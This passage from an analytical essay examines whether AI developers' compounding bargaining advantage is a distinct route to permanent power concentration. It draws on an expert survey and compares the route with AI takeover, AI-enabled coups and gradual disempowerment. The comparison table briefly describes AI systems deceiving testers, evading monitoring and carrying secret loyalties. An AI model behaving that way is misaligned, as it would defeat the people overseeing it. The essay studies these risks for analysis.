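Permanent domination is less bad than extinction. Someone could reasonably prefer a rich world with permanent rulers to a poor one with free elections, whereas hardly anyone would prefer human extinction to either. The best reason to call permanent domination a catastrophe is that it could make moral mistakes permanent. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become policy for ever. Many decent people in those societies saw nothing wrong with practices that now seem appalling. Today's developers presumably have blind spots too, and a generous ruler can have them as easily as a cruel one. When power is spread out, somebody can object, try something different and eventually persuade others.

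This makes the fifth premise plausible if the fourth is true. If the dependence were not permanent, it would be a serious injustice that later generations could correct.

### How 272 experts rated the danger

The largest survey of expert opinion on the subject covers a broader risk than the one in the five premises. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

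The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance they gave to catastrophic harm from four of the risks.

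| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, close to the highest score of 3.49. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and that this creates "self-reinforcing dynamics" that technical measures alone cannot easily reverse.

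The 18% covers outcomes other than the public permanently losing its power. The study defined power centralisation to include unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. A catastrophe could mean authoritarian lock-in, a million deaths, or a financial loss above $100 billion, a threshold of less than 0.1% of world output. An expert who expected AI companies to cause an expensive financial crisis could therefore have given a high rating.

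The rating is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that many specialists rank concentrated power alongside cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether bargaining would be the cause.

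### Whether concentration would reduce other dangers

Someone who accepts all five premises might still welcome concentration of power. A single developer would have no rival to race against and could spend longer on safety. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. If all power belonged to one country, there would be no more wars between great powers. If these dangers threatened human survival, it might be worth accepting a permanent but comfortable loss of influence to avoid them.

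80,000 Hours replies that governments have other ways to manage these dangers, including regulation and international agreements. The experts' ratings partly support this. They thought practical measures would cut racing's chance of causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, and the question did not require a single developer to take control. But the study did not specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

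Getting to a single developer could also be dangerous. Racing might end once only one developer remained, but it could first intensify. If companies and governments believed that the winner would hold power permanently, they would have more reason to cut corners or sabotage their rivals.

The objection is more persuasive about misuse. Some models may be too dangerous for everyone to have, and limiting access to them gives the companies that hold them more leverage. But society can limit who has a dangerous model without letting its owner set the terms. Many countries allow only a few companies to run nuclear power stations, but still regulate their safety and sometimes their prices. Hadshar concludes that it is unclear whether concentration would reduce the other dangers of AI overall. Even if it did, that would be a much stronger reason to restrict dangerous capabilities than to leave the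 companies that hold them unchecked.

### Four tests of distinctness

A new name for a danger is useful if it helps people notice or prevent something that they would otherwise miss. A distinct route to catastrophe should therefore have its own mechanism, warning signs, remedies and end state. The table compares the bargaining route with its four closest relatives:

- In an **AI takeover**, AI systems seize power for themselves.
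- In an **AI-enabled coup**, a small group of people uses AI to seize control of a state.
- In **gradual disempowerment**, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.
- In an **ordinary monopoly**, one company dominates a market but remains subject to the state.

| Route | Mechanism | Warning signs | Remedies | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding bargaining advantage | Each deal weakens the public's position in the next | Worse terms at renewal, fewer real alternatives | Easier switching, collective bargaining, enforceable limits on terms | A few people set terms that nobody can refuse |
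| AI takeover | AI pursues its own aims against people's wishes | AI deceives its testers or evades monitoring | Better training, monitoring and containment | AI systems rule |
| AI-enabled coup | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders | Secret loyalties, military AI that answers to one person | Audits, divided command, AI that obeys the law | A small group rules a state |
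| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Falling pay and less responsive governments | New ways to keep people influential | Few or no people have real influence |
| Ordinary monopoly | One seller keeps competitors out | High prices, few new firms | Competition law and price regulation | Customers overpay, but the state can still act |

The bargaining route works differently from an AI takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies dangers by features such as who acts, how many agents take part and whether events lead directly to harm. In its example of a sudden loss of control, a single AI acts competently and the harm follows directly. In the bargaining route, people make the demands, many parties take part and each gain contributes to the next.

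A coup is also different because it breaks the law and needs force or the threat of it, though it may not need much. In 1967, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, because other forces did not intervene. A company can compound its bargaining advantage without force because the other side agrees to every step.

This route is hardest to distinguish from gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes an existential catastrophe that grows out of current incentives, without a sudden takeover or any single leap in AI's abilities. Much of the process it describes would also weaken the public's bargaining position.

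But the two mechanisms are distinct because either can happen without the other, though they would probably occur together. Suppose hundreds of companies sold equally good AI at cost, and that AI did all the work. No developer could dictate terms, but workers would have nothing to withhold, so people could be gradually disempowered. Now suppose people kept working and paying taxes, but only one company's AI could protect hospitals and banks from attack. That company could demand more from them every year.

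The warning signs are much less distinctive. In its early years, a compounding advantage would look like an ordinary monopoly or a successful business raising its prices. It becomes distinguishable when a company uses its commercial position to weaken the authorities that could restrain it. A supplier that threatened to withdraw a ministry's software unless the government dropped an investigation would be a clear sign, but by then the problem might already be difficult to correct.

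The best practical reason to treat the bargaining route separately is that measures against one danger can miss another or make it worse. An AI trained to obey the law might refuse to help with a coup, but it would still carry out a lawful contract with terrible terms. Nationalising a developer would end its private advantage but put the same AI under the control of officials who might attempt a coup. Longview's twelve funding priorities include work on secret loyalties, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. One covers new market mechanisms and taxation, but none is specifically about making it easier to change AI suppliers or helping customers bargain together.

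The bargaining route has its own mechanism and needs some remedies of its own, but other routes can lead to the same catastrophe. A coup or decades of one-sided deals could leave a few people with all the power that matters, and in either case everyone else would have the same trouble getting it back. Hadshar also sees no clear distinction between power held by people and power held by AI, since many scenarios would involve both.

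### A separate route or a contributor to others

A sceptic could accept that a bargaining advantage can compound and still doubt that it could cause a catastrophe on its own. On this view, the advantage matters because it makes a coup or a takeover more likely. A company that supplies the army's AI could give it secret loyalties, and a government that cannot do without a model may deploy it before anyone has tested it properly.

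Published accounts leave open whether this is a distinct route to catastrophe or a contributor to other routes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists concentration of power as a systemic risk and has a separate category for amplifiers that make every other risk worse. 80,000 Hours treats economic forces as one of three interacting routes to extreme concentration, together with power grabs and epistemic interference. Hadshar thinks one of these might be enough alone, but worries most about combinations. In her interview, she also describes how organisations with powerful AI could use deals in this process, giving others what they want in exchange for being left to carry on with their plans.

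Economic forces would have to be extraordinarily strong to cause a catastrophe on their own. Hadshar notes that a country or company would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. A developer could dictate terms long before it reached that size if its AI were indispensable, but it would still have to stop governments from seizing the AI or building their own. A company would be most tempted to use force or secret loyalties at that point, and its bargaining advantage would then turn into a coup.

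Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a coup if no developer has a large advantage, and a 12% chance if one does. Suppose the advantage also brings a 3% chance of permanent dependence without a coup. The advantage then adds 13 percentage points of risk, 10 of them through coups. The sceptic thinks the other 3 points should be close to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term in their accounting for permanent losses that happen without a disaster, and they point out that leaving it out means assuming its probability is zero.

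The lack of evidence for irreversible commercial dependence suggests the sceptic is right about which part is larger. But even if the direct route turned out to be impossible, a government would have good reason to limit developers' bargaining power, because in this example that would still prevent most of the added risk.
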